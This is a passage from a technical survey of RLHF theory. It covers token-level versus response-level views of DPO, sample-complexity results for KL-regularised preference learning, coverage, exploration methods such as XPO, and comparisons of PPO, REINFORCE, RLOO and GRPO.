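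The optimal policy chooses A over B as the first token by about three to two, even though the average reward under the reference policy is 1 after either token, with A's average being (0 + 2)/2. A is better because the optimal policy also chooses the second token. After A, it can move probability from the bad continuation to the good one, which raises its expected reward to 1.762 at a penalty of 0.328, leaving 1.434. After B, the two continuations are equally good, so moving probability between them gains nothing.

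This advantage depends on how freely the policy can choose. At β = 10, the penalty for departing from the reference policy is so large that A is worth only 1.050, close to the plain average, while at β = 0.1 it is worth 1.931, close to the best reward available. If a fair coin chose the second token, A would be worth exactly 1, and the best policy would choose each first token with equal probability.

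### Rewards, Q-functions and DPO

In the derivation of DPO, a response is a single action with a single reward. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues ask whether DPO still makes sense if every token is an action and any token can earn a reward.

They work with Q-functions, which give the value of taking a particular action and then continuing optimally. Their version includes the reference policy's contribution to the penalty:

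Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V*(s′)

π*(a|s) = exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]/β)

Here s′ is the text after adding a, and V* is the soft value, which is zero once the response is finished because the reward r(s, a) has already been counted. The second formula has the same form as the one that turns a language model's logits into probabilities, with β as the sampling temperature. In the example, A has a Q* of 0.741 as the first token and B has 0.307. A network with these two numbers as its logits gives A a probability of 0.607.

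The paper's central lemma is that reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. Given the rewards, we can compute Q* by working back from the ends of the responses, as in the example. Given Q*, we can compute V* and solve the first formula for r. Two different reward functions can't share a Q*. If we work back from the end to the first token where they differ, everything after it is the same under both, so the Q-values at that token must differ. The proof relies on a text never returning to an earlier state, and Rafailov and colleagues state that it doesn't carry over to MDPs in general.

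Every language model is therefore optimal for some reward function. This is a weak claim, because the reward can favour wrong answers, such as Lyon as the capital of France. The logits also don't determine a single reward, because adding 5 to all of them at one point in the text changes the Q-values but not the probabilities.

The result for DPO is more useful. Combining the two formulas gives

β log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

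Summing this over a response cancels the intermediate values again and leaves the response's total reward minus V*(x). Two responses to the same prompt have the same V*(x), so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula just as β log Z(x) did. The resulting loss is the DPO loss, so a DPO program can fit the token-level model without changes.

The right-hand side of that formula is the token's advantage: how much better off the policy is after writing it, counting any immediate reward. At the optimum, the example has these values:

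| Response | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 |
| AB | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 |
| BA | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |
| BB | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |

The first token of AA was a good choice, but the second was a bad one. The optimal policy therefore divides credit between tokens, even though the rewards were for whole responses.

This doesn't determine a unique reward for each token. Suppose one scheme gives all its reward at the end, 0 for AA and 2 for AB. Another gives 1 for an opening A, then subtracts 1 if the next token is A or adds 1 if it is B. The totals are the same, so labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry formula would make the same choices under either scheme. The advantages are also the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove a general version of this, building on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues about reward shaping, the practice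 of adding intermediate rewards without changing the best policy.

The results above concern the exact optimum. Xie and colleagues show that, for a policy that hasn't reached it, β times the log-ratio of a response equals the response's total reward, minus a constant for the prompt, plus a sum of Bellman errors. Each Bellman error is the value the policy implicitly assigns to a token, minus the sum of the token's reward and the implied value of the text that follows. DPO's loss depends only on the total for each response, so a policy can have the right total but the wrong values for individual tokens.

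Suppose again that the data compare only AB with BA. A policy that starts with A 73.1% of the time and then picks either token with equal probability fits these comparisons as well as the optimal policy does, because it makes AB e times as probable as BA. But its log-ratios assign all the credit for AB to the opening A and none to the B. They also have the same sum for AA, the worst response, as for AB. Comparing AB with AA would reveal the mistake.

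To test whether a trained model assigns credit sensibly in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at the altered words. A few other examples look similar, but the errors are obvious, and the researchers call for a larger study. A simpler explanation may be that training made improbable tokens less probable in general.

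They also tested what the theory implies for generation. Because the values cancel, searching for the partial text with the best combination of reward, reference probability and future value is the same as searching for the most probable partial text under π*. Beam search approximates this search by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. With GPT-4 as the judge, using five beams instead of one raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. This is consistent with searching over a learned reward, since a wider search also finds more of the errors in that reward.

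The paper also offers an explanation for the drop in the probability of preferred responses that Lambert described. The log-ratio, averaged over the reference policy's responses, equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. In the example, the average is −0.240. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before running DPO, which makes those responses typical of its output. The log-probabilities of those responses should then fall on average during DPO, even if training is working as intended.

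### Can a bandit policy write one token at a time?

Despite the equivalence, some researchers still think the choice of model matters. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) object in *DPO Meets PPO* that a bandit policy, which assigns probabilities to whole sentences, "does not capture the autoregressive nature of LLMs", that is, the fact that an LLM chooses each token based on the tokens before it. Ahmadian and colleagues argue instead that treating unfinished responses as states is unnecessary when only complete responses earn a reward.

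The objection fails for ordinary text generation. The ratio given earlier converts any probabilities over whole sentences into next-token probabilities, so the bandit policy loses nothing. Zhong and colleagues agree in an appendix that the two kinds of policy are equivalent when transitions are deterministic.

Their other argument for the token-level model is that a learner may need far fewer samples to find the best response. In one of their examples, with two possible tokens and responses three tokens long, the learner needs eight samples if each response gets a single score, but at most four if every token gets a score. This example compares two kinds of feedback, and a learner who received a score for every token could use the extra information under either model.

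The appendix contains a case where the policies differ. A process starts in one state and moves to one of two others with equal probability, whatever the first action was. A different action earns a reward of 1 in each of those two states. A policy that chooses its second action after observing the state always earns 1, while one that fixes both actions in advance earns 0.5 on average. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a search engine. If the search results can vary, the model should choose what to write after reading them, because a string of tokens fixed at the start can't depend on them.

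### When the equivalence fails

Random transitions also break the identity behind DPO. Zhong and colleagues derive the general form, which has an extra term:

Σ_t β log[π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − V*(x) + Σ_t (E[V*(s′)|s_t, a_t] − V*(s_{t+1}))

The last sum measures luck in the transitions between states. Each term is the expected value of the next state after the action, minus the value of the state that actually followed. If the action always leads to the same state, the two values are equal and the term is zero. Otherwise the terms average out over many attempts but not within a single one, which matters because DPO learns by comparing single attempts.

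This can reverse the answer. Suppose a model can send one of two search queries, which the reference policy chooses equally often, and β is 1. Query A finds a key document one time in five, and the answer then gets a reward of 10. Otherwise it finds nothing, and the answer gets 0. With query B, the answer always gets a reward of 1. The expected rewards are 2 and 1, so the optimal policy sends query A with probability e²/(e² + e), or 0.731.

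Labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry formula now compare attempts with A to attempts with B. They almost always prefer A when it finds the document, and prefer it 27% of the time when it doesn't. A therefore wins 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.27, or about 41.5% of comparisons. DPO fits that figure and sends query A with a probability of 0.415. It favours the worse query because a win by nine points counts the same as a win by one point. Xie and colleagues likewise consider the DPO objective unsuitable for random transitions without further changes.

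Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model avoids this mistake. The reward model would score the three outcomes 10, 0 and 1, and over many samples query A would average twice the reward of query B. The policy gradient remains valid because the search engine's behaviour doesn't depend on the policy's parameters.

The equivalence still holds when some of the text comes from outside the model, as long as the model's own tokens fully determine that text. A calculator that receives "17 × 23" always returns 391, so we can treat its output as part of the transition. The results of Xie and colleagues cover this case, even when the learner doesn't know the transitions in advance. But the probabilities and penalties must count only the tokens that the model wrote. In a conversation, a person can answer the same question in many ways, so the problems with random transitions return.

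Discounting changes the objective. With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives at token T is multiplied by γ^(T−1) when valued from the first token. At γ = 0.99, a 100-token response with a reward of 2 is worth 0.74, while a 10-token response with a reward of 1 is worth 0.91, so the response with the lower reward scores higher. Yang and colleagues suggest discounting as a simple way to encourage short responses, though they report that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. When rewards are negative, discounting favors long responses, because delay shrinks the penalty. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward scale is arbitrary, so with discounting, the choice of zero would affect which responses score higher.

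The one-step model could reproduce the discounted reward by using γ^(T−1) r(x, y) as the score. But if the program also discounts the per-token penalties, they no longer add up to the KL divergence of the whole response, and the one-step model's exact solution no longer applies.

The two models can still be the same problem when some rewards arrive before the end of the response. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given response, so if the rewards depend only on the text, their sum is a fixed number that can serve as r(x, y). The models differ when one includes a reward that the other omits. For instance, a token-level program might add 0.1 for every "therefore" to encourage explicit reasoning, while the response-level score leaves out this bonus. The token-level optimum will then contain more "therefores".

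A length limit can create the same kind of mismatch. If a program gives the learned reward only at the end token, a response that reaches the limit first gets zero. On a hard prompt where every finished answer scores below zero, the policy can then do better by generating tokens until it reaches the limit. The one-step model has the same incentive only if it also scores every unfinished response as zero.

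## What can be proved about learning in the one-step model

If we know the reward, the one-step model has an exact solution. Developers only know which response labellers chose in a sample of pairs, so they have to estimate the reward from those choices and use the estimate instead. Most theoretical work on RLHF is about how many comparisons this takes.

Theorists favour the one-step model because it has no later states to predict. This leaves mainly the statistical problem of estimating the reward well enough on the responses that a good policy would give.

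### Regret, sample complexity and coverage

A policy's shortfall is the difference between its value and the best possible value. The sample complexity of a method is the number of comparisons it needs to bring the shortfall below a chosen level ε with high probability. Sample complexity is the natural measure for RLHF because the final policy matters most.

Regret is the sum of the shortfalls of all the policies used during learning. If the policy in round t falls short by 1/√t, regret over T rounds grows like √T and is about 200 after 10,000 rounds. If it falls short by 1/t, regret grows like log T and is about 10 after the same number of rounds. Regret of order √T corresponds roughly to a sample complexity of order 1/ε², where ε is the target shortfall, so a shortfall ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. Regret of order log T corresponds roughly to a sample complexity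 of order 1/ε, so the same improvement takes only ten times as much.

Coverage is how well the data include the responses that a better policy would give. A learner can't find out which poems people like from data that contain no poems. Coverage matters most in offline learning, where the dataset is fixed. In online learning, the learner can request comparisons of new responses as its policy changes.

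### Fixed data and pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assumed that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. In a language model, the features could be the outputs of a pretrained network with its last layer removed. The learner estimates the weights from n comparisons. There is no KL penalty, so the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward.

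Zhu and colleagues show that the error in the usual method of fitting a reward model shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as much data halves it. They also show that OpenAI's practice of splitting each ranking into pairs converges to the right weights too, although fitting whole rankings at once gives less variable estimates when there is plenty of data.

However, this error is an average over the kinds of comparison in the data, and a policy that maximizes the score may choose a response that rarely appears in the data. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and labellers compare A with B a million times but A with C only once. C wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the fitted reward model scores C above A, and the policy chooses C and loses a full point of reward. The policy's expected loss is therefore 0.27, and more comparisons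 of A with B would not reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this failure can happen in a problem with four actions, where the policy that picks the highest-scoring action falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1. Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest reward still plausible given the data. In the example, one comparison leaves a wide margin of error around C's score, so the pessimistic policy picks A. In their four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n.

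More generally, the shortfall is proportional to √(d/n) times a coverage coefficient, which is small if the data include the features of the best policy's responses, even if they don't cover bad responses. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the first formal analysis of RLHF with the KL penalty in the objective. They argue that the theory should include the penalty because a policy that only maximises a safety score could refuse every request. They keep the linear reward and offer two forms of pessimism. One subtracts a margin of error from the score of each response, and PPO can use the result as its reward. The other subtracts a margin for the policy's average features, which gives a tighter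 bound but is harder to compute. If this second margin measures uncertainty relative to the reference policy, then with high probability the resulting policy is at least as good as the reference policy, however poor the coverage.

For online learning, Xiong and colleagues draw the two responses in each comparison from different policies. The first is the best policy found so far. The second, an "enhancer" policy, is chosen to produce responses that differ from the first in ways that earlier comparisons leave uncertain. If the data already show how much labellers care about length but not how much they care about humour, the second response should differ in humour. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, an iterative version of DPO that collected new comparisons outperformed DPO trained on a fixed dataset.

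### Why the KL penalty helps

Xiong and colleagues derived a sample complexity of order 1/ε², the same as without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues showed that the penalty reduces this to order 1/ε when ε is small enough.

The reason is that a small mistake in the reward does very little damage. Because the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response at the optimum, moving a little probability from one to another costs almost nothing. If the estimated reward has a small error Δ(y) on each response, the shortfall is approximately

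Var(Δ) / (2β)

where the variance is over the optimal policy's responses. An error that is the same for every response has no variance and does no harm.

In the four-response example with β = 1, suppose the learner estimates AB's reward as 2.2 instead of 2. The resulting policy gives AB with probability 0.584 instead of 0.534, and its shortfall is 0.0049. If the estimate is 2.1, the shortfall is 0.0012. Halving the error cuts the shortfall to a quarter. The squared error of the estimate shrinks like 1/n, so the shortfall does too.

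Without the penalty, the policy always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. If every estimate can be wrong by 0.1, the true reward of that response can be almost 0.2 below the best available. If the errors are at most 0.05, the gap can still be almost 0.1. The worst possible loss shrinks only in proportion to the error, which leads to the slower rate.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. In the hardest problems, every algorithm needs a number of samples of at least the order of the smaller of

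log N / (βε) and log N / ε²

where N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate to within ε. The first expression is smaller only when ε is below β. With β = 0.01, for example, the penalty speeds up learning only once the shortfall is already down to about 0.01. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds the same two regimes in bandits without contexts. With K arms, regret is of order (K/β) log² T when the penalty is strong enough, and it returns to about √(KT log T) when the penalty is weak.

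Zhao and colleagues reach the faster rate with a two-stage algorithm. In the first stage, the learner collects feedback on responses from the reference policy, fits a reward function and computes the optimal policy for it. In the second, it collects feedback on that policy's responses and refits the reward to all the data. The first stage needs about D²/β² samples, where D² is a coverage coefficient, and the second needs about 1/(βε). If D² is 100, β is 0.1 and ε is 0.001, each stage needs 10,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Making ε ten times smaller raises the second stage's requirement to 100,000 and leaves the first's unchanged.

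The first stage only has to estimate rewards to within about β. Putting those estimates into the formula for π* then gives a policy that assigns each response the right probability to within a constant factor, so samples from this policy cover the responses that π* is likely to produce.

These figures are for numerical ratings. With comparisons, both stages need more data by a factor of order e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response 5 points better than another wins 99.3% of comparisons and one 6 points better wins 99.8%, so it takes many comparisons to tell these cases apart.

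### Optimism and greedy sampling

Acting on current estimates is risky in an ordinary bandit. If an accident delays a commuter the first time she tries the fastest route, she may never try it again. The standard remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of any action the learner is unsure about. The bonus leads the learner to try these actions and find out whether they are good.

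*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used such a bonus to prove the first regret bound of order log T for contextual bandits with a KL penalty. The bound is proportional to 1/β and to a version of the eluder dimension, which measures how often a reward function that fits the old data can still be wrong about new data.

Wu and colleagues then showed that the learner does not need the bonus. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the optimal policy for the current estimate and one from the reference policy. A labeller compares them, and the algorithm refits its estimate. This is greedy sampling, because the algorithm treats its current estimate as correct. The algorithm's regret still grows only like log T.

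It works because the penalty makes the policy explore. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy. The learner therefore never completely abandons a response because of one unlucky comparison, and any response the optimal policy is likely to give eventually appears in the reference policy's samples.

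How much later depends on β, because the regret bound contains a factor of exp(1/β). The corresponding bound for a fixed dataset shows how large such factors can get. If the data come from the reference policy, Wu and colleagues prove that

(6/β) exp(2/β + 1) log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons are enough for a shortfall of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 12,000 times log(N/δ). With β = 0.1, it is about 8 trillion times log(N/δ).

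Wu and colleagues also prove both rates for general preferences, which may contain cycles. The best previous results for such preferences implied regret of order √T and sample complexity of order 1/ε². The constants are much worse than under Bradley–Terry. At β = 1, the theorem requires about 800 times as many comparisons from a fixed dataset. But these are upper bounds, so they don't prove that general preferences are that much harder to learn.

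In simulations, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism. The simulations had only six actions and used β = 1, where exp(1/β) is just 2.7, so they don't show how greedy sampling would perform with a weak penalty.

### Coverage of long responses

Coverage is harder to achieve with language models because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so a modest change at each token can become a huge gap in coverage. Suppose a better policy gives each token of a good 500-token response 1.1 times its reference probability. It then produces that response 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10²⁰, times as often as the reference policy does.

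The simplest coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy gives a response and the probability that the reference policy gives it. It grows exponentially with response length. For example, if a policy always gives the same 500-token response, and the reference policy gives each token in that response a probability of one half, the ratio is 2^500.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a local version of the coefficient, which includes only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. With rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. The local coefficient can still be huge, because it depends on the single largest ratio, while the divergence is an average. For example, a policy that gives that same response 5% of the time and otherwise follows the reference policy has a divergence of only about 17, but the ratio is still about 10¹⁴⁹.

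The limit of exp(1/β) that Wu and colleagues use does not depend on length, so the optimal policy may be unable to make the improvement we started with. At β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, which allows an average increase of only 2% per token over 500 tokens. To allow 10% per token, β would have to be about 0.021 or lower, making exp(1/β) at least 5 × 10²⁰. The bound avoids exponential growth with length only by limiting how far the policy can move, and longer responses would need a lower β to allow the same change at each token.

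Coverage of features can avoid the problem. The coefficient D² compares the largest possible error in the estimated reward of any response with the average error on the reference policy's responses. If the reward depends only on accuracy, politeness and brevity, a learner can estimate the weight of each from ordinary answers and then score an answer that the reference policy would almost never produce. With d features, a well-chosen reference policy can make D² about as small as d, whatever the length of the responses.

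This works only if the true reward has such a simple form. Suppose the candidate reward functions include two that differ only on one response, which the reference policy gives with probability q. Then D² is at least 1/q, and the exponential growth returns. A large neural network may well be flexible enough to represent two such functions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they hold the features fixed, whereas OpenAI's training of the InstructGPT reward model could change them.

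### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie and colleagues define a coefficient, coverability, that measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover all the candidate policies at once. It does not depend on the reference policy. If there are only two responses, for example, choosing each half the time covers every policy to within a factor of two, even if the reference policy almost never gives one of them.

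Coverability can still be enormous for long responses. The only bound that always holds is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. Coverability is much smaller when the candidate policies mostly give the same responses, but nobody has shown that the policies a large language model can represent do this.

Xie and colleagues use the two-response case to show why exploration matters. Online DPO repeatedly draws pairs from the current policy, collects preferences and retrains. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy that makes the better response so rare that online DPO may never sample it. With a probability that doesn't shrink with β, the shortfall stays at least 1/8 for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

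This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' proof that regret eventually grows slowly even without deliberate exploration. Their bound includes a factor of exp(1/β), so when β is small, the slow growth may begin only after more comparisons than anyone can collect.

Xie and colleagues propose Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which adds one term to the DPO loss. The term lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. At the optimum, β times a response's log-ratio equals its reward minus the prompt's value, so lowering these probabilities amounts to assuming that the prompt has a higher value and therefore that better responses exist elsewhere. The policy moves towards those responses, and new comparisons show whether the assumption was right.

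XPO needs on the order of C log|Π|/ε² comparisons, where C is the coverability and |Π| is the number of candidate policies, ignoring other logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the range of rewards. This bound has no factor of exp(1/β), but it has the slower 1/ε² rate. The proof covers any problem with a random starting state and deterministic transitions, including the token-level MDP, so the guarantee doesn't depend on treating the response as one action. In a small experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with much less preference data.

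New comparisons are expensive, while old ones are often free. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) therefore add a batch of stored comparisons to each round of an algorithm like XPO. They prove that this can require fewer samples than using either source of data alone, and that the stored data don't have to cover the best policy, because online exploration can fill in what is missing.

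### Computation, wrong rewards and new prompts

All these theorems concern how many labels a method needs, but a method that needs few labels may still need more computation than is feasible. Zhao and colleagues assume both their planning oracle and a procedure that always finds the reward function that best fits the comparisons, and real training only approximates these. Pessimism and optimism also require margins of error, which are easy to calculate for linear rewards but not for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be possible to implement directly for a neural network, and suggest that the KL penalty is a rough substitute for pessimism.

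XPO's loss is easy to implement, but it isn't convex, so gradient descent may not find its minimum, as the theorem assumes it will. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β gets smaller, which is also when exploration matters most. Greedy sampling doesn't need the margins of error or the extra loss term, but it still needs the oracle.

Even the label counts are too large to be useful for big networks. The bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions or policies, which for a neural network is usually at least on the order of the number of parameters. By this measure, a reward model with a billion parameters would need billions of comparisons, but OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The theorems can still explain how the amount of data needed depends on β, ε and coverage, but they don't explain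 why so few comparisons were enough.

The proofs also assume that the true reward, preference function or optimal policy is among the candidates. If no candidate can represent factual accuracy, for example, more comparisons won't correct the mistake. Pessimism won't either, because its margin of error shrinks as data accumulate, whether or not any candidate is correct. More data also won't help when labellers consistently prefer a confident falsehood to a cautious truth. A learner with perfect coverage will then learn to produce confident falsehoods, and its shortfall will be close to zero because it is measured against the labellers' preferences.

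Finally, the proofs assume that prompts after training come from the same distribution as before. Moderate changes are manageable if the reward estimate is good, because the shortfall is an average over prompts and is never negative for any of them. If no kind of prompt becomes more than ten times as common, the shortfall can grow at most tenfold. There is no such limit for kinds of prompt that never appeared in training. What the learner knows about the reward may still apply to them, but only if people judge the new responses by the same features with the same weights.

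Experiments suggest that we can't assume training a model on one kind of task will improve it on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning with checkable answers instead of human preferences. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to one model's training made it better at programming, but not at everything else.

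## Training on whole responses or on tokens

The one-step and token-by-token models have the same best policy and, on average, the same gradient. But a training program estimates this average gradient from a limited number of responses, uses each response for several updates, and often rescales the result. Algorithms differ in how they do this, so they can behave differently on the same problem.

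### PPO's mixed arrangement

PPO works in the token-level MDP and charges the KL penalty token by token, so each token earns

r_t = −β log[π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)], plus r(x, y) if y_t is the last token

In the four-response example with β = 1, a partly trained policy might start with A 60% of the time and follow A with B 80% of the time. When it generates AB, the reward is −log(0.6/0.5) = −0.182 for the first token and 2 − log(0.8/0.5) = 1.530 for the second. The sum, 1.348, equals the one-step reward minus the penalty for the whole response.

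PPO's value function is a separate network, the value network or critic. Call its prediction for an unfinished text V(s). After each token, PPO can compare what it expected with what it now expects:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If the network predicted 1.2 at the start and 1.5 after A, the opening A has δ = −0.182 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.118, so it was slightly better than expected. The estimated advantage of a token adds up these differences from that token onwards, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

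Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, a token's advantage depends only on its immediate reward and on the network's predictions just before and after it. Using a prediction in place of the real outcome is called bootstrapping. It reduces noise, but if the network's predictions are wrong for texts that begin with A, the opening A gets the wrong credit no matter how many responses the program samples. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward the response later received minus V(s_t). Errors in V then add noise but no bias.

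Values of λ near 1 can still involve a lot of bootstrapping. At λ = 0.95, the final score has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, and the rest comes from value predictions.

Ahmadian and colleagues tried λ values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 when training Llama-7B on dialogue. Reward fell as λ decreased. They argue that bootstrapping was meant to reduce noise in gradient estimates, which is severe when a policy starts from random parameters. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so there is less noise to remove. A poor value network would produce the same result.

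PPO's other safeguard is clipping. Programs usually generate a large batch of responses and then take several training steps with it, so by the later steps the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO measures the change at each token with the ratio w_t = π(y_t|s_t)/π_old(y_t|s_t), where π_old is the policy that wrote them, and maximises

min(w_t Â_t, clip(w_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â_t)

With clipping at ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the policy gradient once it is 1.2 times as probable as when it was sampled, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it is 0.8 times as probable. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and turning it off slightly improved the reward.

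All this requires up to four large models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network.

### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE needs no value network. It usually subtracts a baseline b from the reward R, which already includes the KL penalty, and follows

(R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

A baseline doesn't change the average gradient as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled response, but it can greatly reduce the noise. In the four-response example, the average gradient for the logit of writing B after A is 0.25 under the uniform starting policy. A single-sample estimate of this gradient has a variance of 0.19 without a baseline and 0.06 with a baseline of 1. If the reward model scored every response 10 points higher, the average would still be 0.25, but the variance without a baseline would be 15.2. Each update would raise the probability of the sampled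 response, good or bad, and it would take a very large number of samples for these effects to cancel. Because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, a baseline is close to essential.

The simplest choice is a moving average of all rewards so far. It takes no account of how hard the prompt is, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can look better than an excellent answer to a hard one. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) fixes this by sampling k responses to the same prompt and using the average reward of the others as the baseline for each:

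A_i = R_i − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards)/(k − 1)

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model R1, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean)/(standard deviation)

GRPO then gives every token in response i the same advantage A_i, but still computes and clips a separate ratio for each token. It usually adds the KL penalty to the loss rather than to the reward.

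Suppose a program at the start of training, when the KL penalty is still zero, happens to sample each of the four responses once:

| Response | Reward | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | −1.333 | −1 | −1.414 |
| AB | 2 | 1.333 | 1 | 1.414 |
| BA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The RLOO column is 4/3 times the group-mean column. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the factor is always k/(k−1). It is the same for every prompt, so changing the learning rate can compensate for it.

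Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, because the standard deviation varies between prompts. If the four rewards were 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the RLOO advantages would shrink to a tenth, while GRPO's would stay the same. The one-step objective is an average of rewards over prompts, so a prompt on which all the responses are about equally good should count for little, but GRPO gives it as much weight as any other. When a program marks answers right (1) or wrong (0) and the policy succeeds with probability p, the division multiplies that prompt's gradient by about 1/√(p(1−p)). This multiplier is about five times larger for a prompt that the policy solves one time in a hundred than for one that it solves half the time.

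The original form of GRPO also divides each response's advantage by its length, so each token of a T-token response gets a weight of A_i/T, whereas REINFORCE gives each token the full A_i. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages the tokens of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly. Among right answers, it encourages the tokens of short ones more. This length bias does not come from the reward, whether we treat the response as one action or as many.

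A variant called Dr. GRPO drops both divisions. As Han and Hu point out, that makes it practically equivalent to RLOO.

### The 2024 comparison

Ahmadian and colleagues set out to show that RLHF doesn't need to model unfinished responses. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model, to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH). GPT-4 then compared each model's output with reference summaries on TL;DR and with the responses that labellers had preferred on HH. The win rates, in per cent, were:

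| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The gap between RLOO and PPO is as large as 32 points, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on whole responses instead of tokens. RLOO also uses several responses per prompt and a better baseline, and a token-level method can use the same baseline, as GRPO does.

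The cleanest comparison is between REINFORCE and the token-level policy gradient, which is PPO with λ = 1 and without ratios or clipping. REINFORCE's win rate was higher by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so all three differences could be due to chance. The methods also used different baselines: REINFORCE used a moving average, and the token-level method used a learned network. In theory the gap should be small, because the two methods have the same average gradient. The experiment supports the claim that modelling unfinished responses is unnecessary, but it is weak evidence that modelling them is harmful.

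PPO did worse than the token-level policy gradient by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Clipping rarely took effect, so bootstrapping is the more likely cause of the gap. But the Llama model that PPO trained on HH gave responses averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the token-level policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. A model that answers questions about its users' problems this briefly has probably learned something odd, and better tuning of PPO might have prevented it.

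PPO nearly matched GRPO in a later comparison on school mathematics, where a program checks the answers. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct to 81.9% with PPO and 82.4% with GRPO, and Qwen3-8B to 91.8% and 92.1%. They used no learned reward model and trained different language models from those of 2024, so the results don't overturn the earlier ones, but they do suggest that a 20-point deficit isn't typical of PPO.

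Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value network have come to dominate, usually with the full observed reward instead of bootstrapping. Some researchers argue that value networks help on long tasks. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, left them out because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to build reliable value networks in a general and scalable way.

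### Probability ratios for tokens and responses

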